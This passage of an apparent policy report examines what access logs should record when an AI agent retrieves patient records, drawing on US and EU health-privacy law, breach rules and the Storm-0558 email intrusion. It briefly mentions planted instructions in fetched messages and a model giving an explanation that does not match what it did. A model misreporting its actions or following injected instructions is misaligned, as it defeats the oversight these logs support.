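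An access log can also correctly record that someone opened a document without showing how little of it they read. Brown, Marquard and colleagues (2014), in *What do physicians read (and ignore) in electronic progress notes?*, tracked the eye movements of ten hospital doctors as they read three notes. The doctors spent the most time on the writer's impression and plan, and read the medications, vital signs and laboratory results very quickly. Each doctor then gave a simulated verbal handover, and only 9% of what they passed on came from outside the impression and plan.

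A saved copy of a model's context is more precise than such a log, but unlike the eye tracking used with the doctors, it doesn't show which parts of the text the model attended to.

### What the HTI-5 rule changed

The Security Rule applies to organisations such as hospitals. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of HHS, runs a voluntary US certification programme for the software they buy. Its criteria on auditable events and tamper-resistance, audit reports, and auditing actions on health information require that certified products be able to record actions on patient data in line with parts of ASTM E2147, protect the log from changes, and let a user sort the entries (ONC, 2024).

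In December 2025 the government proposed to drop these requirements. ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), known as HTI-5, proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 criteria and revising seven. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* marks the criteria for auditable events and audit reports for removal. ONC argued that developers had consistently shown their products could perform many of the certified functions, in some cases for over a decade. It thought certification was probably no longer the main reason for improvements in privacy and security, and it did not expect developers to change their products. Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ONC Certification* called the change notable because the criteria had served as a basic check on functions such as audit logging.

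Most commenters opposed removing the privacy and security criteria, according to the investor newsletter article *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* (Gayed, 2026). Healthcare providers feared that they would have to verify these functions themselves and that developers would remove some to save money. Small and rural providers worried most because they have the least power to get such features written into a contract. The concern seems reasonable for audit logs, because a missing log field causes no trouble in daily work and a hospital might not notice it until it had something to investigate.

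ONC's final rule, released on October 26, 2026, removes 14 certification criteria and revises seven (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). The other 39 remain intact, and ONC preserved the basic privacy and security requirements (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). According to Gayed, HHS abandoned its plan to remove all 13 privacy and security criteria. The three audit criteria are among those 13, so they remain. Most of the rule takes effect on December 28, 2026, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Department of Health and Human Services*.

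ONC's proposal would also add language to the definitions of "access" and "use" in the information-blocking rules to emphasise that both cover automated means, including autonomous AI systems. These rules restrict practices by software developers, healthcare providers and others that interfere with the access, exchange or use of electronic health information.

The change would have made it harder for a software company to refuse an agent's request merely because no person was making it. It would not have established which step in an agent's run counts as access. Like the Security Rule, the information-blocking rules define access as an ability. In the information-blocking rules, it is roughly the ability to make information available for exchange or use. Those rules define "use" as the ability to understand information and act on it, so a record could meet that definition without influencing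 anything the agent wrote.

ONC postponed these changes. Its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), amends Parts 170 and 172 of the health regulations but not Part 171, which contains the information-blocking definitions. The EHR Association (2026), which represents developers of record systems, had raised concerns about the proposed changes and welcomed the extra time to consider them.

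In the final rule, ONC still expects AI systems to connect to health records more often. It wants the certification programme to prioritise FHIR connections that improve automation and go beyond read-only use. It also mentions combining FHIR with MCP, the standard many agents use to reach other systems. An agent that reads records through a certified product in this way should leave entries in that product's audit log.

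## What must patients and data subjects be told about who accessed their records?

HIPAA does not entitle patient C to learn that the discharge summary agent fetched her document. The hospital's audit log may record this, but the American right to a report on one's records covers only information that leaves the organisation. European law would entitle her to more information, but not to some facts that an investigator would need.

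### What an American hospital has to report

HIPAA's Privacy Rule, which governs how organisations may use and share health information, lets patients ask for an accounting of disclosures. This lists the times the hospital released their information in the six years before the request. *Accounting of disclosures of protected health information* (2020), section 164.528 of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires each entry to give the date, the recipient's name and (if known) address, a brief description of the information, and a brief statement of the purpose.

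The Privacy Rule distinguishes disclosure from use. A hospital discloses information when it gives the information, or access to it, to someone outside the organisation. It uses information when its own staff share, examine or analyse it, even if the information doesn't influence an answer. A nurse who opens a chart and learns nothing from it has still used it. Section 164.528 covers only disclosures, so the accounting a patient can request doesn't have to include the agent's searches and retrievals inside the hospital.

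The rule also exempts most disclosures that hospitals routinely make. The wording in Bricker's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations* excludes disclosures for treatment, payment and health care operations. The last category is broad and includes quality reviews and much ordinary administration. A patient whose records have gone to several specialists and an insurer may therefore receive an empty list.

Under these rules, patient A gets no entry for the discharge summary, even though most of it is A's medical history, because the clinic received it for A's treatment. C gets no entry because nothing about her left the hospital. B probably should get one, because sending B's details to a clinic that is treating someone else is hard to describe as treatment of B, and an accounting must include disclosures that broke the Privacy Rule. B's entry would name the clinic and describe what it received.

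But the hospital can only list a disclosure it knows about, and its log entry for the email names only A. Someone would first have to trace the stray detail to B's document, so B's right to an entry depends on the hospital having a log that makes the tracing possible.

If an outside company runs the model, information leaves the hospital earlier, when the agent's software places eight documents in the context and thereby sends their text to that company. HIPAA calls such a company a business associate, and the accounting rule covers disclosures to business associates. But the hospital would normally classify this disclosure as treatment or operations and leave it off the list.

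### What Congress changed on paper

In 2009 Congress passed the Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act, which encouraged hospitals to adopt electronic records. Section 13405(c) removes the exemption for treatment, payment and operations when a hospital makes the disclosure through an electronic health record. Patients could ask about disclosures from the previous three years. Congress left HHS to decide what information hospitals must collect, and told it to weigh patients' interest in the information against the work of recording it.

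With this change in force, A would get an entry for a letter the agent sent through the hospital's record system. A letter sent through a separate email program might not count, because section 13405(c) covers only disclosures "through an electronic health record". C would still learn nothing, since the section adds more disclosures to the list but not internal uses.

### The 2011 proposal for an access report

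HHS then proposed to go further than Congress had required. Its proposal, published in the Federal Register (2011) on May 31, would have split section 164.528 into two rights. Patients could still ask for an accounting, limited to certain kinds of disclosure and to three years. They could also ask for an access report listing everyone, inside or outside the hospital, who had opened their electronic records over three years.

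| Information | Would the access report include it? |
|---|---|
| Date and start time | Yes |
| Who accessed the record | Yes: the person's name if available, otherwise the organisation's |
| What information they accessed | Only if the log had it |
| What they did, such as view or change it | Only if the log had it |
| Why they accessed it | No |
| Whom they later gave it to | No |

HHS gave a sample entry with a date, a time, the name "John, Andrew" and the word "Viewed". It contrasted this with the same facts written as a string of digits and letters, which a patient could not understand without a key. Patients could limit a report to a particular period or person, for example to check whether a relative who worked at the hospital had opened their record. The hospital would have 30 days to reply, with one possible extension, and could not charge for the first report in any 12-month period.

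The argument for the report was that patients care who has read their records and don't much care whether the reader was inside or outside the organisation. A list of disclosures doesn't help a patient who suspects a colleague or former partner on the staff of snooping, because it leaves out internal access. HHS also had a practical reason to report internal uses and outside disclosures together. Most of the organisations that answered an earlier request for comments said their systems could not automatically tell a use from a disclosure, so a report of all access might be easier to produce than a report of disclosures alone.

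The proposal depended on HHS's assumption that the Security Rule already required hospitals to log access to electronic records. HHS therefore expected that most of the data would exist and that systems would need "minimal, if any, changes". It expected the main burden to be combining logs from many systems, including those of business associates. But the Security Rule doesn't require an entry for each record opened, so a hospital could have complied with it and still lacked the data for a complete access report. HHS partly recognised this when it made the field for the information accessed optional.

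The American Hospital Association opposed the access report in its comments, arguing that HHS had misjudged how much patients would value this information and what hospitals' technology could do. The first objection has some merit. Dozens of people may open a patient's record during a hospital stay, and a list of unfamiliar names gives the patient little way to tell a pharmacist doing their job from a clerk with no reason to look.

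A statement of purpose would help with that, but HHS decided against requiring one. Most respondents to its earlier request had opposed it, saying that systems didn't capture the purpose and that making staff enter a reason each time would disrupt their work. About 20%, representing consumers as well as healthcare organisations, said an accounting would mean little without the purpose. HHS replied that patients mostly wanted to know who had looked at their records.

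Few patients had ever asked for an accounting. HHS used this to argue that the burden would be reasonable, since a hospital that received few requests would rarely have to compile a report. But the hospital would still have to log access to every patient's data, because it can't know in advance who will ask. Low demand is also weak evidence that patients aren't interested, because the existing accounting leaves out most of what they might want to know.

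HHS never adopted the access report. In December 2018, it said in a request for public comment on changes to the HIPAA rules that it intended to withdraw the proposal, and it asked for other ideas.

HHS changed the Privacy Rule through a final rule published on November 19, 2026, according to Texas Dentists for Medicaid Reform's *Final HIPAA Privacy Rule affects dental practices’ records access requirements* (2026). The rule, which grew out of a 2021 proposal (Alder, 2026, *HIPAA Privacy Rule Update*), aims to support the coordination of care and strengthen people's rights to their health information. Before its release, the legal blog Inside Privacy (2026) summarised its main changes, which concerned patients' access to their own information and the sharing of information among carers and family. Inside Privacy did not include accounting of disclosures among these changes or among the other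 health privacy rules it highlighted from HHS's plans for the year, so section 13405(c) still appears to lack the regulation that would put it into practice.

### How the access report would have treated an agent

Under the 2011 proposal, both B and C would have learned that someone or something had opened their records, but it is less certain whose name they would have seen. If the agent used the nurse's account, C's report would name the nurse as the viewer, and C might reasonably suspect the nurse of snooping.

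If the agent had its own account, the entry might have named only the hospital. HHS expected that one of an organisation's systems would sometimes read data from another, and it would have let the log list this access under the organisation's name. It encouraged hospitals to describe the system, but worried that requiring this would be a burden and thought patients might have limited interest in exchanges between internal systems.

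That was a reasonable view of, say, a laboratory system passing results to a record system. An agent is different because it can carry information from one patient's record into another patient's letter. An entry saying that the hospital viewed C's record would be accurate but almost useless to her.

The report would also have left out the email, because it recorded who had direct access to the record system, not where the information went afterwards. B would have needed the separate accounting to learn about the clinic. The hospital could have left the disclosure out of the accounting too if it had already sent her a breach notice.

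### What European law counts as processing

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers much more than disclosure. It applies to the "processing" of personal data, which Article 4(2) defines as any operation performed on the data, "whether or not by automated means". The examples include "retrieval, consultation, use, disclosure by transmission" and storage.

This list roughly matches the stages of an agent's run. The GDPR names retrieval separately from consultation and use, so fetching a record counts as processing even if nobody reads it or it has no effect on the answer. If the hospital were in the EU, it would have processed C's data when the agent retrieved her document, even though the software then discarded it.

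But the definition doesn't help much in choosing which stage to call access, because every stage counts as processing, and so does merely storing the search index.

Article 15 entitles data subjects, the people the data is about, to learn on request whether an organisation is processing their data, for what purposes, and to whom it has disclosed or will disclose the data. They can also obtain a copy. There is no general exemption for treatment, so A as well as B could ask where their information had gone. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, ruled in January 2023 that people have a right to know the specific recipients, so the hospital would have to name the clinic.

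Article 15 doesn't mention access logs. A dispute at a Finnish bank led the CJEU to consider whether people can see the information about them in those logs.

### The Pankki S ruling

A man known in the case as J.M. was an employee and a customer of the bank Pankki S. In 2014 he learned that other staff had looked at his customer data several times in November and December 2013. The bank later dismissed him. On May 29, 2018, four days after the GDPR began to apply, he asked who had looked at his data, exactly when, and why.

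The bank refused to name the employees but explained what they had been doing. J.M. had advised a customer who was owed money by someone with J.M.'s surname. The bank's internal auditors wanted to find out whether J.M. was the debtor, which could have meant a conflict of interest. The bank said that the checks had cleared him and that each employee who handled his data had told the auditors why.

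Finland's data protection authority sided with the bank, reasoning that the log data was about the employees rather than J.M. He appealed, and the Finnish court asked the CJEU to interpret Article 15.

In *Case C-579/21* (2023), the CJEU gave J.M. part of what he wanted, holding that people have a right to know the dates and purposes of consultations of their data. The date matters because processing must be lawful when it happens. The court also noted that logs show how often and how intensively staff consulted someone's data, which helps the person judge whether the stated purpose is the real one. An organisation may have to provide a copy of the information in its logs to comply with Article 15.

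J.M. did not have a general right to the employees' names. The GDPR lets people learn the recipients of their data, but the court held that employees who act under their employer's authority and instructions are not recipients. The names are also the employees' personal data. A person can obtain the names only if they are essential for exercising rights under the GDPR, and the organisation must still take the employees' rights into account.

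The CJEU therefore reached nearly the opposite result from HHS's 2011 proposal, which would have given American patients names without purposes. J.M. was entitled to purposes but not normally to names. The American report would be more useful to someone worried that a particular relative had looked at their records, and the European one to someone who wants to know whether the organisation had a good reason for the access.

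The ruling concerned people consulting records, but its reasoning should extend to C's case. The court based the right on the fact that consultation is processing, and retrieval by software is also processing. C could ask when and why the agent fetched her document. The hospital would have to say something like "to prepare another patient's discharge summary", and she could then challenge whether that task required her record.

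The privacy argument for withholding employees' names doesn't apply to a program, so the hospital could tell C that its discharge summary agent retrieved her document without revealing which nurse had started it. It is unclear whether she has a right to this information, because a program isn't a recipient under the GDPR and the CJEU had no reason to consider programs. An outside company that runs the model would probably be a recipient, in which case C could learn its name if it had received her data.

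### The right to see access under the European Health Data Space

The GDPR applies to every kind of organisation. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2025/327* (2025), which creates the European Health Data Space, adds a more specific right for patients. Article 9 lets them see information on any access to their electronic health data made through the "health professional access service", which clinicians use to read the records of people they are treating. The information must show which healthcare provider or other individuals accessed the data, the date and time, and what they accessed.

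Patients will be able to see who accessed their records through an online service, free of charge and without delay, and can choose to receive automatic notifications. The information must stay available for at least three years. Countries may restrict this right only in exceptional circumstances, such as when there is evidence that disclosure would endanger a health professional's vital interests.

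The regulation takes its definition of "access" from the EU's Data Governance Act, which defines it as data use that doesn't necessarily involve transmitting or downloading the data. This definition suits a researcher who analyses data on a secure server without taking a copy, but it doesn't settle whether an agent has used a document that it retrieves and then discards. Article 9's right to information on "any access" suggests a broad reading, though a hospital could still argue that C's document was never used.

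The rules for the logs themselves appear in Annex II. Record systems must include a logging component that records at least the following on "every access event or group of events":

- the healthcare provider or other individuals who accessed the data
- the specific person or persons who accessed it
- the categories of data
- the time and date
- where the data came from

Article 9 entitles patients to know which data somebody accessed, but Annex II requires the log to record only the categories of data. A log could show that the hospital accessed C's "discharge reports" without identifying the one it fetched. That would meet the minimum, but it might not be enough to answer C under Article 9. It would also make it harder for an investigator to check whether the text of a particular report had reached the agent's model.

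The phrase "group of events" also allows some summarising. A hospital could perhaps record the agent's ten retrievals of A's documents as one entry. This seems sensible for A, who would otherwise receive ten notifications about one letter. But an investigator would lose the order in which the agent fetched the documents, unless a separate trace preserved it.

Under the regulation, a maker that claims its high-risk AI system works with the standard components of European record systems must show that the system meets these logging requirements too. But the requirements refer to healthcare providers and individuals, not to programs. As in the 2011 American proposal, an entry might name the hospital without mentioning that an AI agent had read the record.

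The right would also depend on how the agent obtained the documents. If it fetched C's document through the health professional access service, C should see an entry. If it read a copy in a separate search index, the hospital could argue that Article 9 doesn't apply, because nobody accessed her data through that service. C would then have to rely on the GDPR, which also covers copies.

The regulation applies generally from March 26, 2027, but patients' rights under Article 9 start on March 26, 2029 for patient summaries and prescriptions, and on March 26, 2031 for test results, medical images and discharge reports.

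| Rule | What B could learn | What C could learn |
|---|---|---|
| US accounting of disclosures | The clinic's name, the date, the information and the purpose, if the hospital discovers the leak | Nothing |
| HITECH section 13405(c), if HHS put it into practice | The same | Nothing |
| 2011 access report, never adopted | Who opened her record and when, though perhaps only the hospital's name | The same as B |
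| GDPR after Pankki S | When and why the hospital processed her data, and the clinic's name | When and why the hospital processed her data |
| European Health Data Space, from 2029 or 2031 | The provider, the time and the data, if the agent used the covered service | The same as B |

### One log, two readers

The 2011 HHS proposal distinguished between an access log, which is the raw data a system collects, and an access report, which the hospital prepares from that data for a patient. This distinction would be useful for agents too. The Pankki S ruling similarly distinguishes between readers. J.M. normally couldn't have the employees' names, but if he doubted the bank's explanation, he could complain to the data protection authority, which can demand whatever information it needs from the bank.

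The two documents should differ, for example, in how they describe the purpose of the access. An investigator needs to know that the agent fetched C's document during a run that began when a particular nurse asked for a summary about patient A. Telling C all of that would reveal that A had been a patient at the hospital. C needs a general description of the task that leaves out A's identity and probably the nurse's.

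Search results are likewise more useful to investigators than to patients. The list of 40 matches could help an investigator work out why a search for A's history returned documents about B and C. But telling every patient whose document matched would produce many notices about records the agent never opened, and patients might stop reading the notices. If reports to patients started at retrieval, C would still be told about the document the agent fetched, and the search results would stay in the log.

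A hospital can produce the patient's version by removing details from the investigator's version, but it can't reconstruct the investigator's version from the patient's. This matters most for facts that nobody records by default, such as the reason for an access. HHS rejected a purpose field because staff would have had to enter a reason each time they opened a record. An agent's run usually starts with a written request or a scheduled task, so its software could attach a reference to that request or task to each retrieval without asking the nurse for anything. The reference wouldn't prove that a retrieval was justified, but here it would help show that the agent had no good reason to fetch C's document, since a summary for A didn't require C's record.

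## What have breach investigators needed from access logs?

After a data breach, an organisation has to work out whose information was compromised, often within weeks and with little evidence apart from its access logs. If the logs can't show whether health records were compromised, American law generally requires the organisation to assume they were.

### Who has to prove what happened?

HIPAA's breach rule, eCFR's *Notification in the Case of Breach of Unsecured Protected Health Information* (2009), defines a breach as the acquisition, access, use or disclosure of patients' information in a way that the Privacy Rule doesn't permit and that compromises the information's security or privacy. It doesn't define "access" or "acquisition", and the Security Rule's definition of access doesn't apply to it.

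The rule presumes that any such event is a breach. To rebut the presumption, a hospital has to demonstrate a low probability that the event compromised the information. Its risk assessment must consider at least four factors:

- the nature and extent of the information, including how easily someone could identify the patients
- the unauthorised person who used or received it
- whether anyone "actually acquired or viewed" it
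- how far the hospital has reduced the risk

Logs matter most for the third factor, whether anyone actually acquired or viewed the information. Hunton Andrews Kurth's *New HIPAA Omnibus Rule*, a law firm's guide, gives the example of a lost laptop, where a forensic examination might establish whether anyone opened the patient files on it. It would count against the hospital if a thief copied a file without reading it, or read it on a screen without copying it.

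If the hospital decides not to notify patients, it also has the burden of proving that the event was not a breach. Otherwise, within 60 days of discovering the breach, it must write to each person whose information it reasonably believes was accessed, acquired, used or disclosed. The 60 days start when the hospital would have known of the breach with reasonable diligence, so leaving its logs unread does not extend the deadline.

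A missing log therefore hurts the organisation that should have kept it. According to HHS's *Breach Notification Rule*, a hospital may skip the risk assessment and notify people, which may be easier than trying to prove that nobody looked. Patients are hurt too. Some receive a worrying letter about a record nobody opened, and others hear nothing because the hospital never learned that somebody had opened theirs.

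If an outside company runs the agent, the hospital also depends on that company's records. A business associate that discovers a breach must tell the hospital which patients were affected, but only "to the extent possible". A vendor whose log leaves out record identifiers might be able to report little more than the date.

### Access laws and acquisition laws

American states' breach laws differ on which event counts as a breach. California's general law, as FindLaw reproduces it, defines a breach as the "unauthorized acquisition" of computerised data that compromises personal information. The New York State Senate's *Notification; person without valid authorization has acquired private information* (2025) covers unauthorised access as well as acquisition. Both laws apply to medical information.

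New York expanded its definition of a breach in 2019 to include access to information. ZwillGen's *New York Becomes Fifth State to Define a Breach to Include “Access” to Information* (2019) listed Connecticut, Florida, New Jersey and Puerto Rico as the other places that did so.

Suppose an intruder reads a patient's record on a screen and saves nothing. In New York that counts as access, so the hospital should normally notify the patient. In California the hospital could argue that nobody acquired the record. To make that argument, it would need a log that distinguishes opening a record from downloading it.

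Under New York's law, signs of access include indications that someone viewed, communicated with, used or altered the information. Signs of acquisition include indications that someone downloaded or copied it, has a device containing it, or used it, for example to open a fraudulent account. ZwillGen credits New York with being the first state to try to explain what access means, but objects that the law blurs the distinction between access and acquisition by listing use as a sign of both.

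An AI agent's retrieval would blur that distinction further. When the discharge summary agent fetched C's document, its software made a copy, which looks like acquisition, but no person viewed the document. Both states exempt good-faith acquisition by an "employee or agent" of the business for the business's purposes, provided no one then uses or discloses the information without authority. The legislators meant a person or company acting for the business, and it is unclear how the exemption applies to software. Still, a hospital that wanted to rely on the exemption would need evidence of where C's document went after the agent fetched it.

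### Bind and sync in Microsoft's email log

Investigators of email break-ins have long dealt with these questions. Hudak (2024), in *MailItemsAccessed Woes*, writes that clients of the security company TrustedSec very often want to know what an attacker accessed in a mailbox, and that this isn't easy to establish.

The main evidence in Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations, is an event called MailItemsAccessed. CISA's *Microsoft Expanded Cloud Logs Implementation Playbook* (2025), a guide from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, explains that it replaced an older event that covered only administrators' access. The newer event has two types:

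| | Bind | Sync |
|---|---|---|
| What happens | A program accesses an individual message, as when someone uses Outlook in a web browser | The desktop version of Outlook copies messages from a folder to a computer |
| What the log records | The ID of each message | The folder, but not the individual messages |
| What investigators assume about an attacker | The attacker accessed the listed messages | The attacker has the whole folder, and probably the whole mailbox |

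Microsoft doesn't log each message in a sync individually because the number of records would be huge. Doing so might not help much anyway, because once an attacker has copied a folder, they can read it offline, and no server log could show which messages they opened.

Neither type of event shows that anyone read a message, because Exchange records access even when there is no indication of reading, according to Microsoft's current guidance. The records are meant to help an organisation show that an attacker did not reach a particular message. Microsoft gives the example of HIPAA, under which an organisation must report a breach unless it can prove that patient information in a mailbox was not exposed, even though the attacker may have no interest in that information.

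An investigator first works out which mailboxes the attacker entered and when, then looks for syncs that share the attacker's internet address and email program. If there are any, Microsoft advises assuming that the attacker took everything. If there are none, the investigator can use the bind records to list the messages the attacker accessed and check them for sensitive content. The investigator can also start with a few sensitive messages and search the log for their IDs.

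The mailbox's owner may be reading email at the same time as the attacker, so Exchange starts a new record when details such as the internet address or session ID change. If the owner and the attacker open the same message from different addresses, it appears in two records, and the investigator can tell their activity apart. The log also has a field for the application that accessed the mail on the user's behalf, which would be useful if that application were an AI agent.

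To limit log volume, Exchange combines all the binds in a two-minute interval into one record, and it drops repeated binds of the same message within an hour if nothing about the access has changed. This does little harm when a person is reading the mail, but an agent can fetch dozens of messages in two minutes. The combined record may not show whether the agent read a message containing planted instructions before or after it fetched a confidential one, which an investigator might need to know.

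Exchange also capped its logging. According to an older version of Microsoft's *Use MailItemsAccessed to investigate compromised accounts*, if a mailbox generated more than 1,000 of these records in under 24 hours, Exchange stopped recording binds for that mailbox for the next 24 hours. Investigators had to assume the attacker had accessed all the mail during that gap. Microsoft said this affected fewer than 1% of mailboxes, and CISA suggested treating reaching the cap as a possible sign of misuse. CISA still described the cap in January 2025, but Microsoft's current guidance doesn't mention it, so Microsoft may have removed it.

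A cap like this is a poor fit for agents, because logging would stop just when a misbehaving agent was reading the most. Switching to coarser records, as Exchange does for syncs, would be safer than recording nothing.

Both bind and sync correspond to retrieval. The agent fetching 12 documents resembles a series of binds. The overnight job that copies the hospital's documents into a search index resembles a sync, because the record system can't log what anyone later reads from the copy. This is a useful precedent for logging retrievals, but investigators assume the worst about retrieved data partly because they can't examine an attacker's computer. A hospital controls its own agent's software, or can choose a vendor that keeps records, so it can find out what happened to a document after retrieval.

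CISA also describes separate events for searches and sent mail. The search event records the exact words someone typed, which can reveal what an attacker was looking for, but the fields CISA lists don't include the results. The event for sent mail records the subject line and attachment names, and investigators can use the message's ID to find its text and recipients. Because these actions are logged separately, an investigator can compare what someone searched for, what they obtained and what they sent.

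### How the log exposed Storm-0558

In 2023 this log revealed a major espionage operation. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of government and industry experts, investigated it. Its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) describes how Storm-0558, a hacking group the Board reports is affiliated with China, broke into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people. The targets included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

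The attackers had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016. Microsoft's systems used such keys to sign tokens, the digital passes that prove a user has logged in, so the attackers could forge tokens. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let Exchange accept it for organisations' accounts too. The attackers could enter almost any Exchange Online mailbox and look like valid users.

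The State Department noticed them on June 15, 2023. The next day, a rule written by its security staff and known internally as "Big Yellow Taxi" produced several alerts. The rule used MailItemsAccessed records to identify which applications normally accessed the department's mailboxes, and it flagged departures from that pattern. Although the activity could have been innocent and the rule had raised false alarms before, staff investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day.

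The log was necessary for this but not sufficient. The Board heard that few organisations analysed these records in detail because there were so many, and that smaller organisations would find it difficult. The State Department could draw on three years of experience with unusual mailbox access. CISA later imitated the attackers' method and concluded that the attackers could not have avoided generating the records. Being unavoidable in this way is a good property for an oversight log, and Copilot's link-based entries lacked it.

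Even with the log, the State Department found one compromised account only after investigators obtained a copy of a server that the attackers had rented.

### The victims without a log

At the time, Microsoft provided MailItemsAccessed only to customers who paid for its premium audit service. The State Department paid for it, but few if any of the other victims did.

The Commerce Department learned from Microsoft on June 23 that it was a victim. Microsoft then switched on the premium log, which recorded only later activity. Microsoft hadn't collected the earlier records, and as with the Copilot entries that omitted files, nobody could fill the gap afterward. Microsoft shared some other logs and internet addresses, but the Board found that this incomplete data limited the department's ability to assess the damage.

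Microsoft first gave June 21 as the date when the attackers accessed and took the department's data, but audit logs it provided later showed access from June 6. An organisation that used the first date to decide whom to notify would have missed more than two weeks of intrusion.

British victims lacked the log too, so the UK's National Cyber Security Centre could not verify what Microsoft said about the attackers' earlier activity. The Board says the number of emails taken from British organisations is unknown.

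CISA credits MailItemsAccessed with helping Microsoft to identify the victims, but the Board found that Microsoft had not collected these records for the Commerce Department. Microsoft probably also used internal records. It told the department that some of its information came from logging available only to its own teams, so the victims had to take its conclusions largely on trust.

Microsoft considered 46 hypotheses about how the attackers got the key, but it had gaps in its own logs and could not establish how or when they took it. In September 2023 it announced that the attackers had most probably found the key in a crash dump, a snapshot of a computer's memory that software saves when a system fails. Microsoft soon realised that it had no evidence of a crash dump containing the key, but it did not correct the announcement until March 2024.

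### What changed afterwards

Microsoft extended MailItemsAccessed and several other logs to customers with its standard enterprise and government licences, and increased default retention for standard customers from 90 to 180 days. According to CISA, the rollout ran from September 2023 to June 2024. Microsoft told government customers that they could now examine access to email and, if they turned on search records, the text of searches. An administrator still has to turn those records on.

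The Board recommended that the whole cloud industry stop charging extra for security logs and agree with CISA on a minimum standard for them. Under that standard, all access to a customer's business data, including the provider's own, would produce a log that the customer could see for free and the provider would keep for at least six months. For systems that hold signing keys, the Board recommended keeping logs for as long as a key is in use and for at least two years after it expires.

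The recommendation to log "all access" would plausibly cover an AI agent that a cloud company runs on a customer's files. But the Board did not define access, so a provider could still choose which step to record. In the case that prompted the recommendation, the log that proved useful recorded retrievals.

### When staff look without a reason

Hospitals also have to investigate their own staff. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CDPH Issues $675,000 in Fines to 5 Hospitals* (2010) recounts that California passed a law in 2008 requiring hospitals and clinics to prevent and report unauthorised access. The law followed several highly publicised cases of people looking at patients' records inappropriately. In 2010 the California Department of Public Health (CDPH) fined five hospitals a total of $675,000.

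California Legislature's *Health and Safety Code Section 1280.15* (2010) uses a broader test than the state's general breach law, counting inappropriate "access, review, or viewing" of medical information. This suits snooping cases, because a clerk who opens a neighbour's chart may never copy anything. Hospitals originally had five business days to report a case. California Legislature's *AB 1755* (2014) gave them 15 business days from detection, which allows more time to go through the logs.

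CDPH's *Breach of Confidential Patient Medical Information* lists facilities that the department penalised for failing to prevent unauthorised access. The department issued its findings on one of them, Family Healthcare Network in Visalia, in January 2018. Neither the list nor the 2010 fines show whether more detailed logs would have changed any outcome.

In these cases, an access log can show that a clerk opened a chart at 10:02, but usually not whether the clerk needed to. That need can determine whether the access was authorised. FindLaw's *California Code, Health and Safety Code* reproduces a definition from a related part of the state's law, under which access is unauthorised if the person had no "direct need for diagnosis, treatment, or other lawful use".

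In the Pankki S case, the bank filled that gap with what the employees had told its auditors. A hospital can also question a nurse. It can question an agent's model too, but the model may give a plausible explanation that doesn't match what happened, so the hospital needs the original request and the record of the run.

Agents also give staff a new way to snoop. A nurse could ask the agent whether a neighbour has been treated for depression and read the answer without opening the chart. A log of the charts people viewed would not show this, and a log of retrievals that named only the agent would not identify the nurse. The hospital would need an entry that links the retrieved record to the person who made the request, and including the request itself would help.

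### Whom the hospital would have to notify

The outside clinic has now complained that A's discharge summary contains a detail about another patient. The hospital has to decide whose information went astray, and the answer depends on which log it kept:

| Log available | Patients the hospital has reason to investigate, apart from A | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| No usable log | Up to 50,000, everyone in the index | The hospital can't rule anyone out from its records |
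| Retrieval log | B and C | It finds the source of the leak, and must also find out what happened to C's document |
| Context log | B | It finds the source of the leak |
| Log of cited documents | Nobody | It misses the breach |

The hospital must notify people whose information it reasonably believes someone accessed, acquired, used or disclosed. The agent's ability to read a record is weak evidence that it did so, so even with no usable log, the hospital would not automatically have to write to 50,000 people. Staff might identify B by searching the hospital's records for the stray detail, but without the log they could not show that B was the only other patient whose record the agent had fetched.

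If the hospital notified everyone, it would have to tell HHS at the same time as the patients, because the breach involved at least 500 people. It would also have to alert prominent media outlets in any state with more than 500 affected residents. If the breach involved only B and C, the hospital could report it to HHS after the end of the calendar year and would not have to contact the media.

The retrieval log narrows the list to B and C. The hospital may not have to notify C, since HIPAA doesn't count some unintentional access by staff or others acting under the hospital's authority as a breach. This exception applies only if they acted in good faith and within the scope of their authority, and if the access led to no further use or disclosure that the Privacy Rule forbids. The nurse who started the run acted in good faith, but it isn't certain that the exception covers an agent's retrieval.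 Even if it does, the hospital would have to show that C's information went no further, and it can't do that with a retrieval log alone.

The context log can supply much of that evidence because it shows that C's document never reached the model that wrote the letter. Another component could still have sent the text elsewhere, so the evidence would be more convincing with the retrieval log and a record of the software discarding the document.

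B's case is different because her details reached an outside clinic. The hospital could still try to show a low probability that the disclosure compromised her information. The clinic probably has its own duty to protect health records, and it might give assurances that it has destroyed the letter. Hunton Andrews Kurth mentions such assurances as a way to reduce the risk. B might therefore never receive a notice, but the hospital would have to identify her before it could make that judgement.

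In the log of cited documents, the hospital would find two sources, both about A. It might conclude that the model had invented the stray detail and close the complaint. B would then not hear about the disclosure, even though the 60-day period for notifying her could already have started, because a more diligent hospital would have found her document.

The choice of log matters more if the fault is widespread. Suppose the same search error affected 300 summaries, and each run fetched one document like B's, which leaked, and one like C's, which the software discarded. Suppose also that the 600 patients are all different people living in one state. A hospital with only a retrieval log might have to treat all 600 as affected, notify HHS without waiting for the end of the year and alert the media. If it also had a context log, it could make a case for clearing the 300 patients like C, and a breach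 involving the other 300 would fall below both thresholds.

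## Has information been accessed if no person saw it?

No person at the hospital saw patient C's document. The agent fetched it, the software discarded it, and the nurse read a letter written without using it. Under the display definition, nobody accessed C's record, and telling C otherwise would worry her for no reason.

### The case for logging what people see

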